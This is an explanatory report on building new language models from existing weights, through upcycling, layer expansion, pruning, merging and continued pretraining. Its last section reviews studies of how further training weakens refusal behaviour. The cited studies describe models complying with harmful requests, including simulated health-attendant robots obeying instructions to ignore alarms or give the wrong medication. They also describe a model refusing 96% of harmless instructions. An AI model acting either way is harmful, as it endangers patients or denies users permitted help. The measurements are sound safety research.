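After about 50 billion tokens of training, the extended model scored 63.8 on the Hindi test, and the original model with its old vocabulary scored 63.6. On English, they scored 74.4 and 74.8 respectively. The benefit in this case was speed. The same Hindi text took 36% fewer tokens, and the evaluation ran 24.5% faster.

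### Turning one network into many experts

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention block, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers have several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Upcycling builds such a model from a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

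In the simplest version, the developer copies everything outside the feed-forward networks unchanged, duplicates each feed-forward network several times and adds a router with random weights. Doubov, Sardana and Chiley (2024), in *Sparse Upcycling*, made eight copies of each network, which turned a model with 1.4 billion weights into one with 6.7 billion. At equal compute, the upcycled models generally reached a lower loss than models given ordinary continued pretraining, and in some cases their test results were more than 20% better. But large benefits required an additional 20% to 40% of the original pretraining budget, and the larger models could process 34% to 44% fewer tokens per second when serving many users.

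Exact copies are a poor start for experts that should specialise, because they all compute the same thing. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) therefore replaces randomly chosen rows and columns in each copy with new random values. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, combined this with smaller experts to build two multilingual models from Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B base model. The smaller one has 8 billion weights and uses 0.6 billion of them per token. They built it in these steps:

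1. They cut each feed-forward network, which is 3,072 units wide, into 8 slices of 384 units.
2. They multiplied the weights in each slice by 2. The dense model adds the outputs of all 8 slices, whereas the router takes a weighted average, which would make the result about 8 times too small. Each slice has three matrices in succession, so doubling all three roughly restores the size.
3. They copied the slices until each layer had 232 experts, or 29 copies of each slice.
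4. They replaced part of each copy with random values and added a router whose weights were all zero.
5. They trained the whole model on about 5 trillion tokens.

The resulting model still has Qwen's attention layout, and its experts began as partial copies of Qwen's feed-forward networks. In a shorter test on 100 billion tokens, the loss fell much faster with upcycling than with random starting weights.

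A developer can also arrange the copies so that the new model's output initially equals the old one's. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a setup that cuts each network in half, duplicates the halves and duplicates the router's weights to match, so that the router always picks one copy of each half.

### Adding layers where they do least harm

Developers can instead make a model deeper. An earlier method, LLaMA-Pro, inserts new layers at regular intervals, freezes the original weights and trains only the additions. *ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) expands only selected layers. It skips each layer of a base model in turn and measures how much the loss rises on general English and Chinese text. Early layers matter most by this measure, so *ADEPT* copies the layers whose absence raises the loss least.

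In each copy, they set the matrices that produce the output to zero. The copy then contributes nothing at first, and the enlarged model gives exactly the same predictions as its parent. During training, the learning rate for each part of the added layers depends on its estimated importance I for general ability:

$$\text{rate} = 2\,(1-I)\times\text{base rate}$$

A part with an importance score of 0.5 gets the base rate, and less important parts get up to twice that rate. The team recalculates the scores periodically because they can change during training.

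Compared with continued pretraining of all weights, average scores improved by up to 5.58% in the new domain and 5.76% on general tests. The method trained only 15% of the weights and took less than half as long. The results for the Llama 3 8B base model after medical training show where the advantage comes from:

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Chinese medical exam questions (CMB) |
|---|---|---|
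| Original model | 65.3 | 35.6 |
| Training all weights | 59.2 | 61.7 |
| Layers added at regular intervals | 64.2 | 47.1 |
| ADEPT | 65.2 | 61.8 |

Here the model learned no more medicine with ADEPT than with full training, but it lost almost none of its general knowledge. The regularly spaced layers also protected that knowledge, but the model learned much less medicine. In mathematics, the difference between ADEPT and full training was sometimes larger. On a test of school word problems, the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 base model's score rose from 57.6 to 70.5 with ADEPT and fell to 51.9 with full training. The tests cover only base models with up to 8 billion weights, so they don't show whether the method works as well on larger ones.

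### Cutting a model down

Pruning removes part of a trained network, and further training then repairs the damage. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral made models with 14, 8 and 3 billion weights from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion. Mistral pruned the 24-billion-weight model to get the largest of the three, trained that model, then pruned it again to get the next.

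Mistral ran a large batch of text through the network to decide what to keep. It kept the layers that enlarged their input most and, within each feed-forward network, the units with the strongest activity. To narrow the network, it found the directions that accounted for most of the variation in activity, rotated the whole model to line up with them and dropped the other directions. Between the 14-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, the number of layers fell from 40 to 34 and the width from 5,120 to 4,096.

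The company then trained each model to match the parent's next-token probabilities, so the parent supplied both the starting weights and the training targets. On a trivia test, the parent scored 79.3 and the three smaller models scored 74.9, 68.1 and 59.2. But all three beat the parent on a mathematics test, where the smallest scored 60.1 and the parent 55.8, so the further training evidently did more than repair the damage.

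The rotation mixes the parent's weights, so a pruned matrix may not resemble the original even before further training. The part of the model that processes images is much easier to recognise, because Mistral copied it whole and kept it frozen.

Researchers disagree about how much the inherited weights help. *Small LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which networks of the pruned shape, trained from random weights, did as well as the pruned ones or better. That would make the shape more valuable than the weights. *SlimQwen* (2026), however, reports that even heavily pruned mixture-of-experts models are strong starting points for continued pretraining. Part of the disagreement is about which training compute to count. A fair comparison may have to include the compute used to train the parent, but a developer who downloads the parent doesn't have to repeat that training.

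### Merging models by arithmetic

Models with the same parent and the same architecture can also be combined without further training. The simplest method, task arithmetic, subtracts the parent's weights from each specialist's and adds the differences back to the parent:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t\,(\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

θ₀ is the parent's full set of weights, θₜ is the set for specialist t, and λₜ controls how much of that specialist's change to keep. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the parent, 0.56 in a finance model and 0.47 in a mathematics model. If λ is 0.5 for both, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.015 = 0.515. Dorkin and colleagues did the same kind of arithmetic when they added Llama's chat training to their Estonian model.

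In this example, the two specialists change the weight in opposite directions. TIES, another method, is designed to avoid such conflicts. It first discards the smaller changes in each specialist. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If both changes in the example remain after the first step, TIES uses the finance model's increase of 0.06 and ignores the decrease.

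Most research on model merging has used models that were only briefly fine-tuned, so their weights stay close to the parent's. In *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2026) tested merging on models that had undergone continued pretraining. Separate groups had trained the three public models from the Llama 3 8B base model, one each for finance, mathematics and Japanese. The merged versions were tested on 18 financial tasks. Before merging, the average scores were 24.9 for the base model, 35.9 for the finance model, 23.9 for the mathematics model and 25.3 for the Japanese model.

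| Models merged | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Base and finance | 36.5 | 35.7 |
| Base and mathematics | 27.4 | 26.5 |
| Base and Japanese | 26.0 | 26.2 |
| Finance and mathematics | 38.9 | 38.4 |
| All three specialists | 37.8 | 31.6 |

Merging a specialist with its own base undoes part of its training, as the formula shows. The best finance result came from keeping 70% of the change. The mathematics model gained most from merging and outperformed both its original version and the base. Ueda and colleagues interpret the gains as recovery of general knowledge lost in continued pretraining. That is plausible, but they tested only financial tasks, so they didn't measure general ability directly.

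Merging the finance and mathematics models gave the best results. The merged model solved some problems that neither parent could solve, but failed on others that one parent could. For example, when asked for a percentage change in revenue, the mathematics model correctly answered 79.5%, while the merged model added an unnecessary scaling step and answered 0.81%.

Task arithmetic reached the highest score but was sensitive to λ. TIES was less sensitive to the setting for how many changes to keep, but its three-way merge scored below the finance model alone. The table shows the best of nine settings for each merge, so differences of a point or less may not be meaningful. Gains from merging tended to be larger when the models' weights were closer together, but closeness didn't predict whether the merged model would beat its better parent.

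Upcycling can also combine several parents. *DivMoE* (2026) starts from dense models, each with continued pretraining in a different field, such as mathematics, code or science. It slices up their feed-forward networks and uses the slices as experts in one model, so different experts in the same layer come from different parents.

### Carrying over a small part: Solar Open 2

Upstage, a South Korean company, reused a much smaller share of an older model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 250 billion weights, of which 5.69 billion (2.3%) started from the values in Solar Open 1. That is about 5.6% of the older model's 102 billion weights. Solar Open 1 was trained on 20 trillion tokens, according to *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026).

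The new model has the same vocabulary, width and number of layers as the old one, but 36 of its 48 layers use linear attention, a cheaper form suited to very long texts. It also has 320 experts per layer for the router to choose from, up from 128. Upstage copied weights where the shapes and functions still matched:

| Component | Weights | Starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings and output layer | 1.61 billion | Solar Open 1 |
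| Main attention matrices in the 12 standard layers | 0.91 billion | Solar Open 1 |
| Query and output matrices in the 36 linear-attention layers | 2.42 billion | Solar Open 1 |
| Other linear-attention weights | about 2.5 billion | Random |
| Shared expert, which processes every token | 0.75 billion | Solar Open 1 |
| Router and the experts it chooses from | about 241.7 billion | Random |

The company chose not to copy the old experts to fill the 320 places because it was concerned that the copies would remain too similar. Jiang and colleagues accepted that risk and relied on partial random replacement to make their experts diverge.

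To measure the benefit, Upstage trained two versions of a 200-billion-weight test model that differed only in their starting weights. The version with the transferred weights reached a loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, about 41% fewer than the 21.5 billion the other needed. This saving was measured only in early training. Solar Open 2 trained on about 12 trillion tokens, so the roughly 9 billion saved would be less than 0.1% of the run. The advantage was still growing at that point, but the test doesn't show whether it lasted. In the *Solar Open 2* model card, Upstage claims only a better starting point and faster early convergence.

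### Descent by component

Solar Open 2 inherits its embeddings, its shared expert and much of its attention from Solar Open 1, but not the experts that make up most of its weights. Even within a single linear-attention block, the query matrix is inherited but the key matrix is not. A percentage for the whole model would not show this, and neither would a test that looked only at the experts. Tests that locate inherited layers can give a more precise answer, but they have to allow for weights being copied, sliced or rotated, as can happen in upcycling, which critics alleged in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model.

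A single "parent" field is also too simple for a merged model. The finance and mathematics merge has two immediate parents, both descended from Llama 3 8B, each with its own training data and licence. Every weight can reflect both parents, so the merged model, unlike Solar Open 2, can't be divided into inherited and new components.

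## What specialisation gains and what it costs in general ability

Continued pretraining almost always lowers a model's loss on text from the new domain. Developers also want the model to write better code or answer medical questions more accurately, and to keep most of its other abilities. Some have achieved large gains and lost little general ability, while others have ended up with specialised models no better than the ones they started from.

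Few published results isolate the effect of continued pretraining, because most developers follow it with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or merging and compare only the finished model with the original. Many also start from a chat model, and continued pretraining can make it lose the instruction-following it learned in post-training.

### From lower loss to better code

*Composer 2 Technical Report* describes one of the largest examples. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them per token. The report doesn't specify whether these weights came from before or after Kimi's own post-training. Cursor compared Kimi with DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 on knowledge of software libraries, ability to track many edits to a file, and loss on Cursor's private code. DeepSeek did better than Kimi on the last two, but Kimi answered 83.2%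 of the knowledge questions correctly and DeepSeek 68.9%. Cursor left tests of agentic coding out of this comparison because reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically.

Continued pretraining had three phases. Cursor used most of the compute to train on a code-heavy corpus in sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase used sequences of 256,000 tokens, and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning covered specific coding tasks. Each doubling of the amount of training reduced the loss on Cursor's private code by roughly the same amount. Cursor also trained extra layers to predict several tokens ahead, which makes the finished model faster.

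Cursor tested whether a lower loss still helps after reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a smaller coding model from Alibaba. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then trained each on the same small fine-tuning set and with the same reinforcement learning setup. Copies with a lower loss after fine-tuning earned a higher reward after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Because the later training was the same for all three, this is good evidence that the benefit of continued pretraining lasts through reinforcement learning. But three copies of one model can't show how far the relationship extends.

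Composer 2's reinforcement learning took place in simulated Cursor sessions with the same tools as the real product. The model attempted each task several times, and training favoured the better attempts. Cursor rewarded correct code, good style and clear communication, and penalised unnecessary effort, especially on easy tasks. During training, Cursor also had to correct side effects, such as the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

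Cursor then compared Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 on two public tests and on CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' coding sessions. CursorBench tasks have shorter descriptions than those in the public tests and need much larger code changes, with a median of 181 lines.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, developer's own score | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
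| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The size of the gain depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi when both use Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Kimi's developer reported. The gain on CursorBench is much larger, but Composer 2 had trained in the harness used for that test and Kimi had not. The report gives no token count and no scores outside coding, so any loss of general ability is unknown.

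Singh and colleagues measured the effect of continued pretraining more directly in their embedded-software model, which started from the Olmo 3 7B base model. Perplexity fell from 4.06 to 1.20 on text from the new domain and from 3.92 to 1.33 on the nine held-out repositories. This means the probability the model typically gave the correct token rose from about 25% to 83% on the domain text and 75% on the held-out repositories. In their abstract, Singh and colleagues attribute these results to training on 5.2 billion tokens, or about 36% of the corpus, but the figure for that share in their training log is 8.6 billion.

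The held-out result may be too favourable. The nine repositories include STM32CubeF4 and CMSIS, libraries that embedded projects often copy into their own code. Leaving the original repositories out of the training data doesn't remove those copies, so the model may have trained on some of the test text. The model also beat Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger general model from Anthropic, in 8 of 13 code-completion categories. But the measure was how many tokens matched the original code, which favours a model that reproduces the usual wording and doesn't show whether the code works.

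### Gains in languages and professions

The Estonian experiment by Dorkin and colleagues shows how much the choice of base model matters. The team adapted both Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained mainly on English, and Apertus 8B, a multilingual model that was already better at Estonian. The scores below are averages on Estonian and English tests before and after continued pretraining.

| Base model | Estonian, before | Estonian, after | English, before | English, after |
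|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0 | 69.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| Apertus 8B | 63.6 | 68.0 | 72.9 | 74.4 |

Llama gained 15.5 points in Estonian and lost 1.5 in English. It overtook Apertus in Estonian despite starting almost 10 points behind. After post-training, Estonian speakers who compared the two in conversation also preferred the Llama version. A base model's initial skill in the new language was therefore a poor predictor of its final skill. Llama's better English scores suggest that it was the stronger model overall, which may have helped it learn, but two models are too few to establish this.

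A specialised corpus can improve scores for reasons unrelated to its speciality. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, adapted three chat models to German medicine and named the results DeFineMed. To build the corpus, they had a language model label about 260,000 German web pages as medical or not, trained a small classifier on the labels, and used it to select 7.3 million pages from a collection of 428 million. They trained each model on this corpus twice, then merged it with its original version to restore its ability to follow instructions. The scores are averages on four German medical tests.

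| Chat model | Training tokens | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.1 billion | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.1 billion | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.2 billion | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The strongest original model gained the least. The team also trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B on the same number of tokens of random German web text, less than 1% of it medical. That copy scored 61.7 before merging, so nearly half of Qwen's 5.8-point gain came without a medical corpus, probably from more training on German. Using medical text instead added the other 3.2 points, but each average has a standard error of about 1.6, so that difference may be partly due to chance. On the medical exam questions, the copy trained on random text scored slightly higher than the one trained on medical text.

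### What the models lost

The Estonian base model lost little of its English ability, but users would have noticed a larger loss in the chat version. They would compare it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model, and the Estonian team deliberately kept its post-training light. The last column shows the version to which the team added half the difference in weights between Meta's chat and base models.

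| English test | Meta's chat model | Estonian chat model | Estonian model with Meta's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 81.1 | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| School mathematics | 77.1 | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 63.9 | 66.1 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 52.4 | 36.6 | 36.4 |

Merging fully restored the model's instruction-following and mathematical ability, but only part of its general knowledge and none of its resistance to misconceptions. It also raised the Estonian instruction-following score from 51.7 to 61.4, even though Meta's chat model scored only 38.0. The team suspects that the added weights carry instruction-following skills that work in any language.

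In the German medical study, both 7-billion-weight models improved on general tests, but the larger model got worse at school mathematics. Its score fell from 65.0 to 53.8, and merging raised it only to 56.9. All the tests were in German, so the study did not test whether the models got worse in English.

Exam scores also did not reflect some changes in the quality of written answers. Doll and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to choose between pairs of answers to medical questions. It preferred the adapted Qwen model to the original 66% of the time, and Qwen's win rate against the original 24-billion-weight model rose from 9% to 31% after adaptation. But it preferred the original 24-billion-weight model to its adapted version, even though the adapted version had better exam scores. A separate check found that the adapted Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up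 from 12 before adaptation, which a hospital would probably notice sooner than a seven-point gain on multiple-choice questions.

Developers with more money can repair more of the damage. In *Thomson*, a Thomson Reuters technical report from August 2026, Chen, Parker and colleagues adapted two chat-trained Qwen models to law, tax and journalism. They selected 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion. About a third were from the company's own documents, a third from rewritten versions of those documents, and a third from replay. The rewriting turned one court opinion, for example, into a lesson with questions and answers. After continued pretraining, the team used merging, preference training and reinforcement learning. The computing for the larger model's final training run cost less than $450,000, but the company puts the total cost of development at about $40 million.

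| Tests | Original Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 |

The overall gain is a poor measure of what continued pretraining achieved. About a third of it comes from a single test of political neutrality, on which the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, largely because of separate training to change the model's values. A version given only that value training already scored 74.6 on long documents, so continued pretraining can't explain the gain on long documents either. The largest improvement in law, from 70.6 to 85.7, was on a test of agentic legal work, where reinforcement learning probably contributed a lot. Scores fell for factual accuracy and robustness as well as coding, although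 the report describes coding as the only area with mild forgetting.

The smaller Thomson model, built on Qwen3.6-35B, gained only 2.5 points in law, about half as much as the larger one. This reverses the pattern in German medicine, so a stronger starting model doesn't always have less to gain. The legal corpus was much larger than the medical one and included private documents, which the original models are unlikely to have seen.

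Chen and colleagues also isolated the effect of continued pretraining. They varied the learning rate, the number of tokens (20 to 200 billion) and the share of the changes kept in merging, then gave every version the same amount of post-training. Gentle methods, such as LoRA, a low learning rate or a short run, reduced forgetting but reduced learning by about as much. After post-training, those versions were no better than models that had skipped continued pretraining. The best results in both law and general ability came from long training at a high learning rate, followed by a merge that kept only a modest share of the changes. Keeping the learning rate low may therefore matter less when the developer plans to merge afterwards.

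### The dispute over medical models

Many developers have announced medical models that score well on medical exams, but a high score doesn't show that the medical training helped. Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared medical models with the exact models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. Many of the medical models did no better than the originals.

The choice of prompt matters because a developer may unintentionally pick wording and examples that suit the new model. The original model may then do badly on the same prompt for reasons unrelated to medicine, and the difference would look like medical knowledge gained in training.

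The required form of the answer can have an even larger effect. Dorkin and colleagues tested Llammas, an older Estonian model, on everyday reasoning questions with two possible answers. The base version got 76% right when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave the two answers. The chat version had to write its answer and scored 1%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the chat version must have failed at the format. Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem while testing their training data, and found that comparing probabilities gave the most reliable results, particularly for models that had become worse at following instructions.

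Later evidence is more favourable but still mixed. The DeFineMed models beat the models they were built from on medical tests. However, Doll and colleagues used a standard format with one worked example and didn't look for the best prompt for each model, so their results don't fully answer the criticism. Their control with random German text also suggests that much of the gain came from better German. In the *ADEPT* study, medical training brought a far larger gain on Chinese medical exam questions.

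Both studies tested models on medicine in languages other than English. General models have probably been trained on a lot of English medical text, so they have less to gain from an English medical corpus. This may explain why continued pretraining looks more useful in these studies than in Jeong and colleagues' comparison, but testing this properly would require repeating that comparison with current models in several languages.

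Specialised models can also fall behind newer general ones. BioMistral, a 2024 model made by further training Mistral 7B on English medical papers, averaged 43.6 on the German medical tests, while a later general release of Mistral 7B averaged 49.7. The German tests put BioMistral at a disadvantage because its medical training was in English, but a German hospital choosing between the two would still have been better off with the general model.

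Leaked test questions can distort comparisons between the original and adapted models in either direction. If the new corpus contains them, the adapted model may score higher because it has memorised the answers. If the original model had already memorised them, further training may erase the answers, and the lower score will look like a loss of ability. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, after it found that leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory.

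Chen and colleagues removed test material from their corpus by searching for sequences of 13 words or tokens that also appeared in the tests. This catches copied passages but can miss paraphrases and translations, and it can't remove test material the original Qwen models had already learned. Cursor avoids public leaks by writing its own tests from private work, but outsiders can't check whether those tests are fair.

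### Adding the domain from the start

All these developers added specialised text after general pretraining. DatologyAI, a data-curation company that also helped prepare Thomson's corpus, tested whether including that text from the beginning works better (*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, 2026).

The company trained base models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. Some saw only general text. For others, between 0.1% and 5% of the training text came from one of three special collections: music in symbolic notation, mathematical proofs or chemistry. Each collection had only about 300 million tokens, so a 5% share meant repeating it about 33 times. DatologyAI then trained every model on the special collection alone, stopping when the loss on held-out text no longer improved. Early inclusion gave better results in all three domains:

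| Domain | Lower final loss | General-only pretraining needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times as many tokens |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times as many tokens |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times as many tokens |

Loss fell only slightly, but accuracy on a mathematics test rose by up to 6 points. In mathematical proofs, the small model that saw the proofs early in training beat a model with 3 billion weights that saw them only at the end. In chemistry, the same approach closed only 23% of the gap to the larger model.

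DatologyAI's explanation is that a model trained on the domain early needs to change less later. It reaches a low loss before it starts to memorise the small collection, and it forgets less general knowledge. Replay in the later training didn't remove the advantage. With a 10% share of replay, models that hadn't been trained on the domain in pretraining improved, but they remained well behind those that had, even when the latter used no replay.

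The advantage was larger for domains that were rare in the general text. The company tested this with much smaller models trained to translate from English to Japanese. Including translation examples early reduced the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary pretraining text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. The Estonian results fit this pattern in one respect, since the base model that was weaker in Estonian gained more from training on it.

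Adding specialist data earlier is not always better, though. With only 30 million tokens of music, the model saw the same pieces so often during a long run that it began to memorise them. Introducing the music in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than including it throughout. A 10% share of music gave the lowest loss in runs under 30 billion tokens, but 2% to 5% was better by 200 billion.

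These experiments used far less specialised text than the Estonian or Thomson projects, so they don't show that early inclusion would have the same advantage over continued pretraining on tens of billions of new tokens. Anyone starting from a released model also can't include the domain early, because the original pretraining is over, so they would have to train a new model from scratch. DatologyAI argues that this can still save money, because a small specialised model is cheaper to run than a larger general one. It estimates that training and running a specialised model with 1 billion weights becomes cheaper than fine-tuning and running a general one with 3 billion after about 1 trillion tokens of use. A popular coding assistant could process that many tokens, but a single hospital probably never would.

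## What happens to refusals and other safety training

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a crime. Further training can weaken these refusals even when the new text contains nothing harmful. How much a model can lose depends on the kind of model the developer starts with. The German medical models and Thomson began as chat models, so they had refusals to lose, whereas the Estonian and embedded-software models began as base models.

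Base models do not normally refuse anything, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) points out. The safety of a product built on one therefore depends mostly on the new developer's post-training. If that developer only teaches the model to follow instructions, the model may follow harmful ones too.

A base model has some of the groundwork for refusal. The same paper compared activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text, in chat models and their base models. In chat models, one combination of these numbers, called a direction, largely controls refusal. The base models already expressed that direction in a similar way, so safety training seems to connect an existing signal to refusal instead of creating a new one. The last part of pretraining can also affect how well refusals survive. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026),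 the choice of text for the final 500 million tokens changed how much refusal the models later lost in preference training.

### Why harmless text can weaken refusals

When a chat model is trained further on medical text, the training objective doesn't reward it for keeping its refusals, so *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats their weakening as ordinary forgetting. In its experiments, 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code.

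Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, argue that forgetting is too general an explanation. They first find the few directions that control refusal in the original chat model. They then measure how much of each training update lies along those directions:

$$\text{interference} = \frac{\lVert BB^{\top}\Delta h\rVert}{\lVert \Delta h\rVert}$$

Here Δh is the update's change to the activations for a harmful request, and BBᵀ keeps only the part along the refusal directions. If an update moves the activations 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units at right angles to it, the total movement is 5 units and the interference is 3/5, or 0.6. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, interference rose from 0.12 to 0.46 over 1,000 steps, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 7% to 41%. Harmless data plausibly weakens refusals in the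 same way, but these measurements don't establish this.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the harmless examples that most weaken a model's refusals. From a set of 15,000 they chose 3,000 in different ways and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on each selection. The original model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests. Compliance rose to 18.4% after fine-tuning on the examples that produced the largest gradients, 12.7% after a random selection and 5.8% after examples near the median.

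The large-gradient examples tended to require very short answers, but the chat model had learned to give long ones. Training on these examples also moved the model's predictions back towards those of the base model. This fits a theory, called elasticity, that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour because the pretraining corpus was so much larger than the safety data. Continued pretraining could have a stronger effect of this kind because raw domain text looks even less like a chat answer, but Bach and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

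A model that has stopped refusing may still detect that a request is harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model's activations can still contain information about harmfulness while it gives a harmful answer. This may be why a little safety training can often restore refusals.

### How much chat models lose in short fine-tuning

The largest reported losses come from Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on one field after another, using LoRA and 5,000 examples per field. Their safety score averages three results: the refusal rate on harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. The table also shows two remedies they tested on the same sequence of fields.

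| Method | Original | After medicine | After law | After code | After finance | After science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The order of the first three fields made little difference. With ordinary LoRA, the score after training on all three was between 40.5 and 44.9 in every order. Mistral 7B Instruct did about as badly, with its score falling from 88.7 to 39.2.

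The absolute scores are harder to interpret. *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li and Lee, 2024) reports a truthfulness score of 44.6 for the original Llama 2 7B Chat, on a test with the same name as the one Guo and colleagues used. With that score, the three-part average could not exceed 81.5 even if the other two results were perfect. Guo and colleagues presumably scored truthfulness differently, so their numbers are useful for comparing methods within their study but not for comparison with other studies.

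Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that LoRA fine-tuning on three quite different harmless datasets did similar damage to refusals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model refused 61% to 66% of harmful requests, depending on the test, after training on school mathematics, 62% to 67% after medical exam questions, and about 60% to 66% after general instructions. Ten harmful examples did much more damage, leaving refusal rates of 25% to 31%.

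*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found much smaller losses. It trained LoRA adapters for three small chat models on about 9,500 to 15,000 examples per field and tested the models on 200 harmful requests. The figures are the percentages of these requests that the models did not refuse.

| Chat model | Original | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
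|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

TinyLlama refused no requests at the start, so its refusal rate could not fall. Across the other two models, including versions trained on deliberately misleading data, the average increase was 3.3 percentage points.

An earlier version of the paper wrongly reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70.2% of requests after legal training. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model often wrote a curly one, so the program counted those refusals as compliance. The corrected figure was 10.2%. The corrected method still counts any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a failure, even if the answer is harmless.

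Paramkusham used the same LoRA rank and peak learning rate as Guo and colleagues, so those settings don't explain why their results differ so much. The two studies used different models, training data and scoring. The evidence supports the claim that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but it doesn't support a general estimate of how much.

### Medical models compared with their general counterparts

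*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

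Seven of the 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their general counterparts. On average, the medical models' rates were 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference well within what chance could produce. UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, were consistently safer than the general versions, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion.

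These finished products were trained in different ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of medical text. UltraMedical, for example, may be safer because of something in its post-training. Some models also had limited room to get worse, since every Llama model in the study already broke the rules in more than 60% of cases. The results do show that training on medicine doesn't by itself guarantee that a model will be safer than a general one.

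Among the 17 models with the highest violation rates, a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly lowered the average rate only a little, from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, the smaller MedGemma also refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make it useless as a health attendant.

### Direct tests of continued pretraining

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, often with adapters that train under 1% of a model's weights. Two older studies tested continued pretraining on a billion tokens or more, and both adapted Llama 2 to Traditional Chinese.

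Li and Lee started from the 7-billion-weight chat model and trained all its weights on 1 billion tokens. They measured toxic output and truthfulness, but not refusals.

| Model | Toxic output, English | Toxic output, Chinese | Truthfulness, English | Truthfulness, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.30% | 24.80% | 39.0 | 45.9 |
| Chat model | 0.03% | 0.22% | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Chat model after continued pretraining | 0.05% | 5.74% | 40.2 | 48.5 |

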